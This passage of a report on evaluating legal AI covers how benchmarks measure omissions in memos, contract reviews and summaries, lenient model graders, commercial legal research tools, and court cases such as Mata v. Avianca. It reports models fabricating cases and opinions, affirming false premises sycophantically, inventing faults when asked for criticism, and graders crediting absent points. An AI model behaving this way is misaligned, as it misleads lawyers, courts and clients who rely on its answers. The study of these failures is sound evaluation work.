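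SPEC could go wrong at this earlier stage because it can find a missing fact only if the legal requirement that makes the fact relevant is on its checklist. Suppose it worked from a summary of the tenant's statute that lacked the 10-day limit. The first agent would leave the limit off the checklist, the second would have no reason to look for the date of the notice, and the third might catch the error only if it could reproduce the statute from its training. SPEC could then declare the facts complete and tell the tenant that she may object. It would have committed both failures while following its procedure correctly, and the adviser would see a checklist with every item satisfied.

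People who want to build such a system can't always get good guidance. Colorado's guides are not public, so other researchers can use the 250 questions but can't fully reproduce the experiment. Afane and colleagues suggest that publishing such guidance may be important for responsible development. Publishing it would also let claimants see which facts to include from the start.

The missing facts in all these tests are more clear-cut than those in real disputes. The researchers removed a fact they knew was decisive, so they knew what the model should have asked. In real claims, as Afane and colleagues note, information may be ambiguous rather than absent, accounts may conflict, and lawyers may disagree about whether a fact matters. The farmer might remember that the document mentioned cornstalks but not what it said about them. A grader would then have no deleted sentence to compare with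 the model's answer, and would have to judge whether the model had asked enough.

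## Open-ended legal work: measuring what was left out

Someone has to work out what a memo, a contract review or a summary of a judgment should contain before anyone can tell what it left out. A grader can check every sentence of a memo for the tenant and still miss that it omits the 10-day limit.

### Required points and their weights

To measure omissions, legal experts usually first list the points that a good answer must contain and weight each one by its materiality, meaning how much it affects the legal result. A grader then marks each point as present or absent.

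For the tenant who asks about her deposit after getting 30 days' notice, experts might agree on four points worth ten marks in total:

- The notice is too short, because the statute requires 60 days (3 marks).
- She must object within 10 days of receiving it (4 marks).
- If she objects in time, she need not leave after 30 days (2 marks).
- She can recover her deposit in a certain way when she does leave (1 mark).

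Here are three invented replies. The last column shows the mark after deducting a quarter of a mark for each immaterial point and two marks for each wrong one.

| Reply | Required points present | Weighted marks | Immaterial points | Wrong points | Marks after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the deposit | 3 of 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves out the deadline | 3 of 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
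| Lists 20 possible issues | 4 of 4 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 2.5 |

A plain count of points gives the first two replies the same score, although only one of them could cause the tenant to lose her home. Weighting the points corrects this but still ranks the list of 20 issues first. The list drops to last place only when deductions are applied.

The deductions also set a cutoff for how likely an issue must be to matter before it is worth mentioning, much like the cutoff for citing a holding. If mentioning an issue earns w marks when it matters and loses q marks when it doesn't, the cutoff is q/(w + q). With the figures above, a possible deadline is worth mentioning if it has a 6 per cent chance of mattering, while a point worth one mark needs a 20 per cent chance. Careful lawyers do roughly the same, raising a serious issue at a lower probability than a minor one.

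Evaluators more often weight whole criteria than single issues. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) used the marking criteria for a Polish examination in which candidates write a judgment. The criteria give 30 of the 100 marks to the use of legal provisions and 2 to vocabulary. This prevents elegant prose from making up for bad law, but it doesn't show which missing provision would have changed the outcome.

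If the experts leave an issue off their list, no model loses marks for omitting it, and a model that spots it may lose marks because the point is treated as immaterial. Graders therefore need a way to record correct, relevant points that are not on the list, and someone has to review those points before the scores are final.

### Clauses that models failed to find

A contract review is easier to mark than a memo, because the required content is a passage in the contract. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models to find 41 kinds of clause in 102 real commercial contracts. Law students supervised by lawyers had already labelled the relevant passages. For about 70 per cent of the 4,128 questions, the contract doesn't contain the clause, so the right answer is "no related clause".

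Liu and colleagues call it "laziness" when a model says that a clause doesn't exist although it does. Yes-bias can't explain this omission, because the model is wrongly answering no. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B did this for 30.6 per cent of the clauses. Gemma 3 4B never did, which the researchers call impressive for a small model.

Their other scores make Gemma's result look much less impressive. They publish F1 and F2, and count an answer as correct only if it covers the whole marked passage. Let T be the number of correct answers and W the number of clauses offered where none exists, each divided by the number of questions that have a clause. Then, if the researchers pooled all the questions,

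T + W = (4 × F2 − 2.5 × F1) / (2.5 × F1 − F2)

T = F1 × (1 + T + W) / 2

GPT-4.1 has an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, so T + W is 1.17, T is 0.69 and W is 0.47. The contracts lack the clause in 70 per cent of the questions, which means GPT-4.1 offered a clause in about 20 per cent of the cases where there was none. The table shows the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Whole clause found | Incomplete or wrong passage | "No related clause" | Offered a clause where none exists |
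|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 24% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 35% | 3% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 34% | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 49% | 40% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 35% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 69% | 0% | 85% |

Gemma 3 4B avoided false denials because it almost never reported that a clause was missing. It offered a passage for 85 per cent of the clauses that didn't exist, and when a clause did exist, it found the whole clause less than a third of the time.

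Most of the difference in "laziness" among the other models comes from how readily they answer. They are about equally good at telling whether a clause exists, with a d′ between 2.1 and 2.4 on the bell-curve measure. Reasoning reduced Qwen3 8B's false denials from 25 to 11 per cent but more than doubled the number of clauses it wrongly offered. The proprietary models are, however, better at copying out the whole clause once they have found it.

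Which tendency is better depends on who checks the work. On average, a contract in the test contains about 12 of the clauses and lacks 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a lawyer about 14 irrelevant passages per contract and wrongly mark almost no clauses as absent. The compressed Qwen model would give fewer than two irrelevant passages but wrongly mark nearly four clauses as absent. A lawyer can dismiss an irrelevant passage in seconds, but has to reread the contract to find a clause wrongly marked as absent.

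The F-scores weight all 41 kinds of clause equally. GPT-4.1 mini reached an F1 of around 0.9 at identifying the governing law and the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability and the notice needed to stop a renewal. A buyer would usually want the liability and renewal clauses far more than the names of the parties, which are on the first page. Weighting the clauses by materiality would lower the model's score considerably.

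### Gaps planted in contracts

A missing clause can also make a contract dangerous. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute in which the lack of a waiver of consequential damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee.

To test for such gaps, the researchers altered real contracts to produce more than 7,500 flawed versions. They used a Gemini model to insert five kinds of flaw, including omissions and direct contradictions. Each kind has two forms, one that makes the contract inconsistent with itself and one that makes it conflict with the law.

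In the simplest task, a model reads a contract and says whether it contains any discrepancy, yes or no. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92 per cent of the contracts that were missing something legally necessary, but its accuracy over altered and original contracts together was only 48 per cent. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to calculate how often each model also flagged the originals.

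| Model | Flagged contracts with a planted legal omission | Flagged original contracts (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 81% |

None of the four models flagged the altered contracts meaningfully more often than the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes, meaning "there is a flaw", to nearly everything, so its bias toward yes looks like vigilance. Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe this as a strategy of high recall and low precision, which is too generous if the model can't tell the altered contracts from the originals.

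Some of the flags on original contracts may be justified, since real contracts contain flaws. If so, the question is too broad to measure whether a model noticed the planted flaw. It's harder to explain why Llama and GPT-4o-mini flagged the originals much more often than the altered versions. Guessing would have given roughly equal rates, so the altered contracts may differ from the originals in some way unrelated to the planted flaws.

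In a harder task, the model must list every flawed passage and explain what is wrong with it, rather than answer yes or no. Adding one worked example to the instructions made models miss fewer planted flaws but wrongly flag more passages. The example made them more likely to report flaws overall, as reasoning did for Qwen3 8B.

The matching rule in this task has a loophole. A listed passage counts as a match if it shares a single sentence with a planted flaw, and passages that overlap the same flaw form one group. A model that returned the entire contract as one passage would therefore miss no flaws and make no false flags. It would still have to explain the flaws, which the tested models did badly. The graders, which were also models, gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness.

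It is also unclear how material the planted gaps are. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, but three language-processing researchers reviewed the individual flaws. They checked a quarter of them and accepted 98.6 per cent of those. A contracts lawyer might have considered some of the deletions harmless.

### Missing precedents in examination answers

An examination answer must cite the right authorities as well as identify the right issues. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on papers from the 2023 examination for Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers who may file cases in the Supreme Court of India. Five Advocates-on-Record marked the models' answers alongside those of the year's top candidate, without being told who had written each one. The marking scheme deducted marks for invented or wrong citations. These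 are the average marks.

| Paper | Top candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 82 | 68 | 60 | 41 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72 | 72 | 64 | 59 |
| Leading cases | 74 | 62 | 46 | 51 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the top human scores on India's multiple-choice law examinations, and it matched the top candidate on ethics. On leading cases, four of the five advocates put Gemini between 12 and 18 marks behind and one gave equal marks, though the researchers describe this result as a statistical tie too.

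The advocates' comments help explain the gap. Models left out controlling precedents. For example, an answer about curative petitions (last requests for the Supreme Court to reconsider its own judgment) omitted *Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra*. In other answers, a model named the right case but didn't say why it mattered. The same scripts contained much of what the advocates called "slop": basic principles that the question took for granted, remote hypotheticals, and disclaimers.

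Omission and padding can easily occur together. A model that can't identify the controlling case can still write a page about natural justice, which makes the answer look finished. A marking scheme that only checked for errors would miss the omission, because the padding may be accurate.

The study can't show how often models omit a controlling precedent, because the advocates gave overall marks instead of checking each answer against a list of authorities. Their marks also varied widely. One advocate gave the top candidate's procedure paper 69, and another gave it 98. The comparison was probably not fully blind, because some answers began with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", which few human candidates would write.

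### Counting key points

*Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to break a reference answer into a list of key points and check whether each one appears in the text under evaluation. The score is the share of points that appear. The paper applies this method to four Chinese drafting tasks: summarising facts, giving reasons, writing a defence and reaching a verdict.

The scoring gives all points equal weight and does not penalize extra content, which may explain some strange rankings. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, averaged 81 per cent, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 with 65 per cent. SaulLM-7B, a legal model trained only on English, had the highest score for verdicts, 89.7 per cent, but it got 5 per cent on a Chinese test of fact extraction and judgment, the lowest accuracy of all 17 models.

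The score seems likely to reward something other than legal reasoning, though Zheng and colleagues suggest that such reasoning may carry over from one language to another. But they also warn of "keyword stuffing", because the models did worse on a separate check of whether their text was logically consistent with the reference.

The score also doesn't measure padding. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a wordy summary of a dispute over the late delivery of a house and scored 54.8. The researchers say that the score reflects the excess detail, but their formula has no term for it. Either the summary must have lacked nearly half of the key points or GPT-4o must have failed to recognise them.

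### Arguments missing from summaries

Models often accept incomplete summaries when judging them, as in *TriBench-Ko*, but they may do better or worse when writing their own. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured how complete models' own summaries are, using 1,049 Canadian court opinions. Annotators had marked the sentences that state a legal issue, a reason or a conclusion. These sentences make up 7.7 per cent of the opinions but about two-thirds of the human-written summaries, so a summariser has to find a small amount of important text in a long document.

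The evaluation breaks each required argument into small factual statements. A grading model labels each statement as correct, missing or wrong in the summary. This separates omission from misstatement, which a single quality score would combine. An argument's coverage is the share of its statements that the summary gets right, and the overall score is the average coverage across all arguments.

| Summary written by | Coverage |
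|---|---|
| Humans | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 |

The best models left out or misstated about a quarter of the required content. Doubling model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no difference, although the smallest models did much worse. The tests covered only small models that anyone can download, so the figures don't show how much a leading model would omit today.

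The human score of 0.98 may exaggerate the gap. If the essential arguments were chosen partly from the human summaries, those summaries would contain nearly all of them. A second lawyer who summarised the same opinion might have chosen different arguments and scored well below 0.98.

Averaging over arguments can hide a serious omission. Suppose an opinion has an issue and a conclusion with one statement each, and a reason with eight statements. A summary that includes the issue, the conclusion and only two statements from the reason has a coverage of (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75, although it contains 4 of the 10 statements. Such a summary gives the outcome but very little of the reasoning, much like the incomplete summary of the Korean mortgage case.

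Training can improve coverage. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 summaries by the larger Qwen3-14B raised its score from 0.66 to 0.78. This measure also does not penalize extra text, so such comparisons are fair only between summaries of similar length. One of the study's prompts requires an exact number of words, which is a simple way to prevent a model from gaining coverage by writing more.

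### Lenient graders

Most of these scores depend on a grader model that decides whether a point is present. If the grader is biased toward answering yes, it credits points that are missing, and the results don't count those omissions. The tested model can then look thorough even if it has no such bias itself.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 14 models. The models judged feedback on students' 366 faulty Python programs, and human experts had marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Most models accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5 per cent, but accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8 per cent.

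Overall accuracy concealed the problem because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid.

Jain and colleagues use a formula that shows what such a grader would do to a coverage score. Let g be the true share of required points in a memo, a the share of present points that the grader credits, and r the share of absent points that it correctly marks as absent. Then

reported coverage = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

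If a = 0.96 and r = 0.25, a memo that contains 60 per cent of the required points scores 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.88. A memo that contains 40 per cent scores 0.83. Both look fairly complete, and the difference between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 4.

An evaluator who knows a and r can reverse the calculation:

g = (reported coverage − (1 − r)) / (a + r − 1)

The result is very sensitive to r. If the evaluator put r at 0.30 instead of 0.25, the corrected coverage of the first memo would be 68 per cent instead of 60. The evaluator therefore needs many human-marked examples in which the point is absent. Using such examples from five models, Jain and colleagues applied a version of this correction and reduced the largest error in their estimates of a model's precision to 1.2 per cent, compared with 17.6 per cent for the worst single grader.

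Adding more graders was of limited help. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback, because the lenient models outvoted the others. Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 voted against raised this to 30.9 per cent.

These rates come from programming, so they may not apply to law. Checking whether a memo mentions a 10-day limit is also easier than judging whether advice about a program is right, though judging whether a memo deals adequately with an issue is closer to the task in the study.

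### A Polish examination marked twice

Karp and colleagues had three models each write a judgment for the 2025 entrance examination of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50.

| Judgment written by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
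|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed, and it gave the worst and the best almost the same mark. GPT-4o and the committee gave GPT-4.1 and Claude similar marks for language, so nearly all of their disagreement about those two was over legal substance.

Bielik's judgment shows how a lenient grader can miss omissions. According to the committee, it failed to address key allegations, including one about payment of the fee, and offered no real interpretation of the law. It cited only provisions that the examination paper had already mentioned. A grader that checks whether relevant provisions appear could give it high marks, even though a lawyer checking whether they were applied to the facts would give it none. Experts can reduce this problem by writing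 required points as complete propositions ("the appeal is late because...") instead of topics ("the deadline for appeals").

One case and three judgments are too few to establish how lenient model graders are in general, and much stronger graders than GPT-4o now exist. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which isn't about law, three newer models checked the same answers. Claude 4.6 passed 63.5 per cent of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 passed 41.7 per cent. So not all model graders are lenient, but changing the grader can move the score for the same answers by more than 20 points.

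Two graders can also disagree mainly about completeness. In the contract study by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 scored the same explanations. GPT-4o gave higher marks than Gemini for completeness in every comparison and lower or equal marks for clarity in nearly all of them, so GPT-4o was not simply the more generous grader.

A model's marks can correlate highly with human marks and still be too generous. Zheng and colleagues defend GPT-4o as a grader because its scores on 100 answers correlated with experts' scores at 0.92 or more, but its average was about 15 per cent higher than the experts' on every measure they report. A correlation shows whether two graders rank answers similarly, and it would be perfect even if one of them added 15 per cent to every mark. A high correlation can therefore support a claim that one model omits less than another, but not that a model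 covers 85 per cent of what matters.

### Critics that invent weaknesses

Telling the grader to be critical, the obvious remedy, can cause the opposite error. In 2026 Guttenbeil, a practitioner, described a model that invented weaknesses when asked for criticism. A single account doesn't show how common this is, but it fits the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reported discrepancies in nearly every contract, altered or not. The Polish committee similarly complained that GPT-4.1's judgment dealt with a problem that wasn't in the case.

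A request for criticism implies that there is something to criticise. A model that therefore invents a fault in a sound memo has overcomplied, even though its answer sounds independent. If the tenant's adviser asks "What is wrong with this letter?" and the letter is fine, the useful answer is "Nothing that affects the result." An invented fault could lead the adviser to spend one of the ten days rewriting the letter, or to remove a correct argument from it.

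Evaluators can check for both errors by giving the grader matched pairs of memos. For example, they could take 100 memos that lawyers consider complete, make a copy of each without the deadline, and ask the grader whether each of the 200 memos states the deadline.

| Invented grader | Credits the deadline when present | Marks it absent when absent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 97 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.635 |
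| Harsh | 60 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.79 |
| Asked to quote the sentence | 94 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 0.935 |

The last row adds another safeguard. If the grader has to copy out the sentence that makes the point, a simple program can confirm that the sentence is in the memo. This prevents the grader from crediting a point with no text behind it, though a lawyer still has to check a sample to see whether the quoted sentences make the point. Similarly, a model asked for criticism can be required to name the missing point and explain how it would change the outcome, so that a lawyer can reject an objection that would change nothing.

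## Deployed tools, court records and studies of users

Lawyers often use commercial products that search a legal database and write an answer from the documents they find, rather than from a prepared summary or a list of five holdings. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Evidence about how these products fail in use comes from product tests, court decisions and studies of users, and almost all of it concerns false statements rather than omissions.

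### Three research products in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They publicly registered their 202 queries before running the test, so they couldn't pick questions afterwards to make a product look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They ran the queries between March and May 2024.

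The researchers scored every answer by hand. An answer was "hallucinated" if it contained anything false or cited a source for something the source doesn't support. It was "incomplete" if the product declined to answer, gave irrelevant information, or cited nothing for its main claims. Otherwise it was "accurate". A fourth scorer, who worked only from the written criteria, agreed with the original scores on 85.4 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

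The fifth column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers, and is calculated from the published rates.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 words |

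Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate by giving far fewer usable answers. It searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often found nothing relevant. When it did answer with citations, it was wrong nearly half the time.

Westlaw's answers were the longest, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement, but length explains only part of the difference. If Lexis+ AI had kept its own error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, its rate in the fifth column would have risen from 21 to about 31 per cent, still well below Westlaw's 44.

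All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from abstaining.

### Why an accurate answer may still omit something

Magesh and colleagues counted a true answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question. If the tenant's lawyer asked how a tenant can resist a 30-day notice, an answer that cited the 60-day statute but left out the 10-day limit would count as "accurate". Their "incomplete" label covers refusals and missing citations, so it doesn't measure omission.

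Some omissions still counted as hallucinations, because they made the rest of the answer false. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but left out that the court had struck the law down in that case. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying a firearm in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. It left out a later part of the article it cited, which covered the federal appeals court's decision there that the relevant law was unconstitutional. A missing deadline would not count as a hallucination, because the rest of the answer would still be true.

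An omission can also begin in the search. For a bar examination question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful-death claim after a crash, Ask Practical Law AI found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The search failed because the product had not first identified the real issue, which was negligence. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, 34 per cent of those by Ask Practical Law AI and 20 per cent of those by Westlaw. These shares exclude searches that missed the best authority but still led to a true answer about a lesser one.

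Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the product writes the sentence first and adds citations later, leaving out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If they are right, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad citations removes the only sign that the sentence is wrong.

### False premises in the products

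Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions. One was a request for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights. Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can violate these rights but negligent interference cannot, and cited cases for both points. Westlaw's product and GPT-4 also often corrected the premise.

Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated on questions with false premises, but it refused to answer the vast majority of them. Since it also failed to give a usable answer to most of the sound questions, its record is weak evidence that it recognised false premises. The scoring was generous here too, because for this category alone a refusal counted as correct if the product said it had found no relevant sources. That makes sense when no such case exists, but it would also reward a product that gave the same reply to every question, as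 with Llama 2's denials.

The researchers found sycophancy behind 6 per cent of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, 3 per cent of those by Ask Practical Law AI and none of Westlaw's, or about two, one and zero answers. With 22 false-premise questions, even a product that accepted none of the premises could have a true acceptance rate as high as 13 per cent. Some premises were also easy to doubt, such as the idea that a pedestrian commits theft by blocking sunlight from a solar panel, whereas the tenant's belief that 30 days' notice is enough is much more plausible.

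A product that searches a database can still accept a false premise. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case decided by another judge. This answer would meet the narrow definition LexisNexis used in its marketing, in which a citation is free of hallucination if it links to a real document.

### What has changed since 2024

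UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) repeated these rates as a range of 17 to 33 per cent, although LexisNexis had released a second generation of its product soon after the test ended. The figures describe products from more than two years ago, so a lawyer choosing a tool today can't assume they still hold.

Anthropic released what is now Claude Legal Solutions in 2026, and Google put Gemini Enterprise for Legal into preview three months later. Both connect a model to outside legal databases. According to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*, no independent audit comparable to that of Magesh and colleagues has yet covered either company's legal tools. Anthropic says its model Opus 4.7 scored 90.9 per cent on a test of legal reasoning, but that score doesn't show how often a finished research product leaves out a controlling case.

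Progress in reducing these errors seems to have been uneven across newer models. Demir reports that *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. These were general models, so the result doesn't give a rate for products that search a legal database. Such products still lead to problems in court. In October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

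### The question in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known court case about a chatbot's errors, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT in 2023 to oppose a motion to dismiss an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors.

One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, later filed screenshots with the court showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was. When Schwartz asked for its source, it replied that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases it had given him were fake, and it replied that they were real too.

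ChatGPT's answers all affirmed that the cases existed. The first reply looks like yes-bias, because the question invited a yes and the correct answer was no. The last reply fits that explanation less well, because ChatGPT answered no when a model with a habit of saying yes should have agreed that the other cases were fake.

At least three explanations fit that pattern. ChatGPT may have tended to affirm that any case exists, however the question was worded. It may have given the answer that Schwartz evidently hoped for, which would be sycophancy. Or it may have had no way to check the cases it had invented, and continued a conversation in which it had already presented them as real. The two questions also concerned different cases, so one is not an exact reversal of the other.

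An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking about many real and invented cases in new conversations, using both wordings, then repeating the questions in conversations where the model had supplied the cases itself. If the model accepted invented cases only after supplying them, a general bias towards answering yes would explain this poorly. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, about Supreme Court cases the researchers had invented, it accepted about two-thirds. That makes a bias towards yes plausible for that generation of models, but one exchange about invented cases can't establish it.

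When the court and the opposing lawyers later questioned the citations, Schwartz and his colleague submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. This step is easier to classify, because a request for the text of an opinion assumes that the opinion exists. By producing the text, ChatGPT went along with a false premise, though it had introduced the premise itself. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, mainly because they had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them.

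### What courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has collected such decisions in a database since April 2023. Demir counted 2,203 matters in it on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42 per cent, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A wrong pick in Demir's experiment would be the same kind of error if it reached a court.

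A single matter can involve several kinds of error. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The count of 933 also does not identify causes. A model may have misread the case, a search may have returned nothing better, or a lawyer may have insisted on finding support for a weak argument, which is the only one of these causes that would involve a leading request.

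Ontario's Law Society Tribunal described something close to overcompliance in a decision about the lawyer Shahryar Mazaheri. He had used an early version of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to draft a written argument for an appeal, and the draft contained fabricated citations and invented legal principles. In June 2026 the tribunal ordered him to pay $31,150 in costs. Engadget reported that the adjudicators described language models as "strongly predisposed to giving an answer" instead of indicating that they don't have one.

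The adjudicators' remark fits the finding that models choose a holding when none is correct, and it concerns the failure to abstain, not a preference for answering yes. But they made it in a decision about one lawyer's conduct and had not compared the model's behavior on law it had learned with its behavior on law it had not, so it adds little to the experimental evidence.

In another case, reported in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct its own errors and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion, so some of the arguments were evidently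 sound despite the false quotations. The judge had no particular reason to investigate whether the brief also left out a good argument.

### Errors that never reach the database

Charlotin lists a case when a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The list is far from complete even for such cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases that researchers search.

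Misused cases are harder to notice than invented ones, because someone has to read a case to see that it is misused, whereas a court can often expose an invented case with a quick search. The 42 per cent may therefore understate how common misused authorities are compared with invented ones. A failed search does not prove that a case is invented, however. *Who Checks the Citations?* collected 27,949 distinct citations from real briefs, and about 10 per cent of them were missing from the free database CourtListener, mostly because they used the numbering systems of Westlaw or LexisNexis.

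Omissions are even less likely to enter the record, because nobody has to answer an argument that a lawyer never made. The judge or the opponent sometimes finds an authority that a brief left out, but lawyers overlooked authorities long before language models existed, so the omission doesn't suggest that a model wrote the brief. An invented case, by contrast, now makes a judge suspect AI immediately.

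Suppose that 100 of 10,000 briefs written with AI contain a false citation and 500 contain a serious omission. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | False citation | Serious omission |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs with the error | 100 | 500 |
| Share that the court notices | 40% | 10% |
| Share of those that a published decision attributes to AI | 50% | 1% |
| Expected number in the database | 20 | 0.5 |

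False citations would appear 40 times as often as omissions in the database, although omissions were five times as common in the briefs. If only 20 briefs had a serious omission, the expected number of recorded omissions would be 0.02. A researcher would find about 20 false citations and probably no omissions in either case, and so could not tell which failure was commoner. (The real database would exclude most omissions anyway, because an omission isn't hallucinated material.)

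The court record is also a poor guide to trends. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reported that the number of court cases with AI errors fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have begun to check their citations, or judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them. If lawyers now run every citation through a checking program, false citations could become rare in court while omissions continue at the same rate.

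The database also does not show which tools are safest, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with each one. Most of its entries involve general chatbots, especially ChatGPT, and The Straits Times reported that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable. They may be, but far more people use ChatGPT, and many of the people in the database had no lawyer.

### High confidence and wrong answers

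Users may not check a model's answer when the model seems confident, which makes its errors more likely to reach a court. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer systems on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. The systems had to give a verdict, the statute supporting it, and their confidence from 1 to 10. The study counted how often a system was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10.

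| System | Correct | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 7 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 14 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 19 | 19 | 9.1 |

John and colleagues report confident errors as a share of all 60 scenarios, so the figure depends on both how often a system is wrong and how often it is confident when wrong. ChatGPT had the fewest confident errors despite having the highest average confidence, because it was usually right. A student who checked only answers with a confidence below 9 would have caught 3 of ChatGPT's 7 errors, 5 of Perplexity's 14, and none of Meta AI's 19.

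In one scenario, a seller breaks a contract and the buyer immediately pays someone else to complete the work, without giving the seller notice. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice before the buyer can recover that cost, but Perplexity invented a notice period of seven days. In another scenario, the question was whether a 2018 reform applies to older contracts. Meta AI gave a firm answer with a confidence of 10 and did not mention that the Supreme Court of India had recalled the ruling on that point, so its answer showed both overcompliance and omission.

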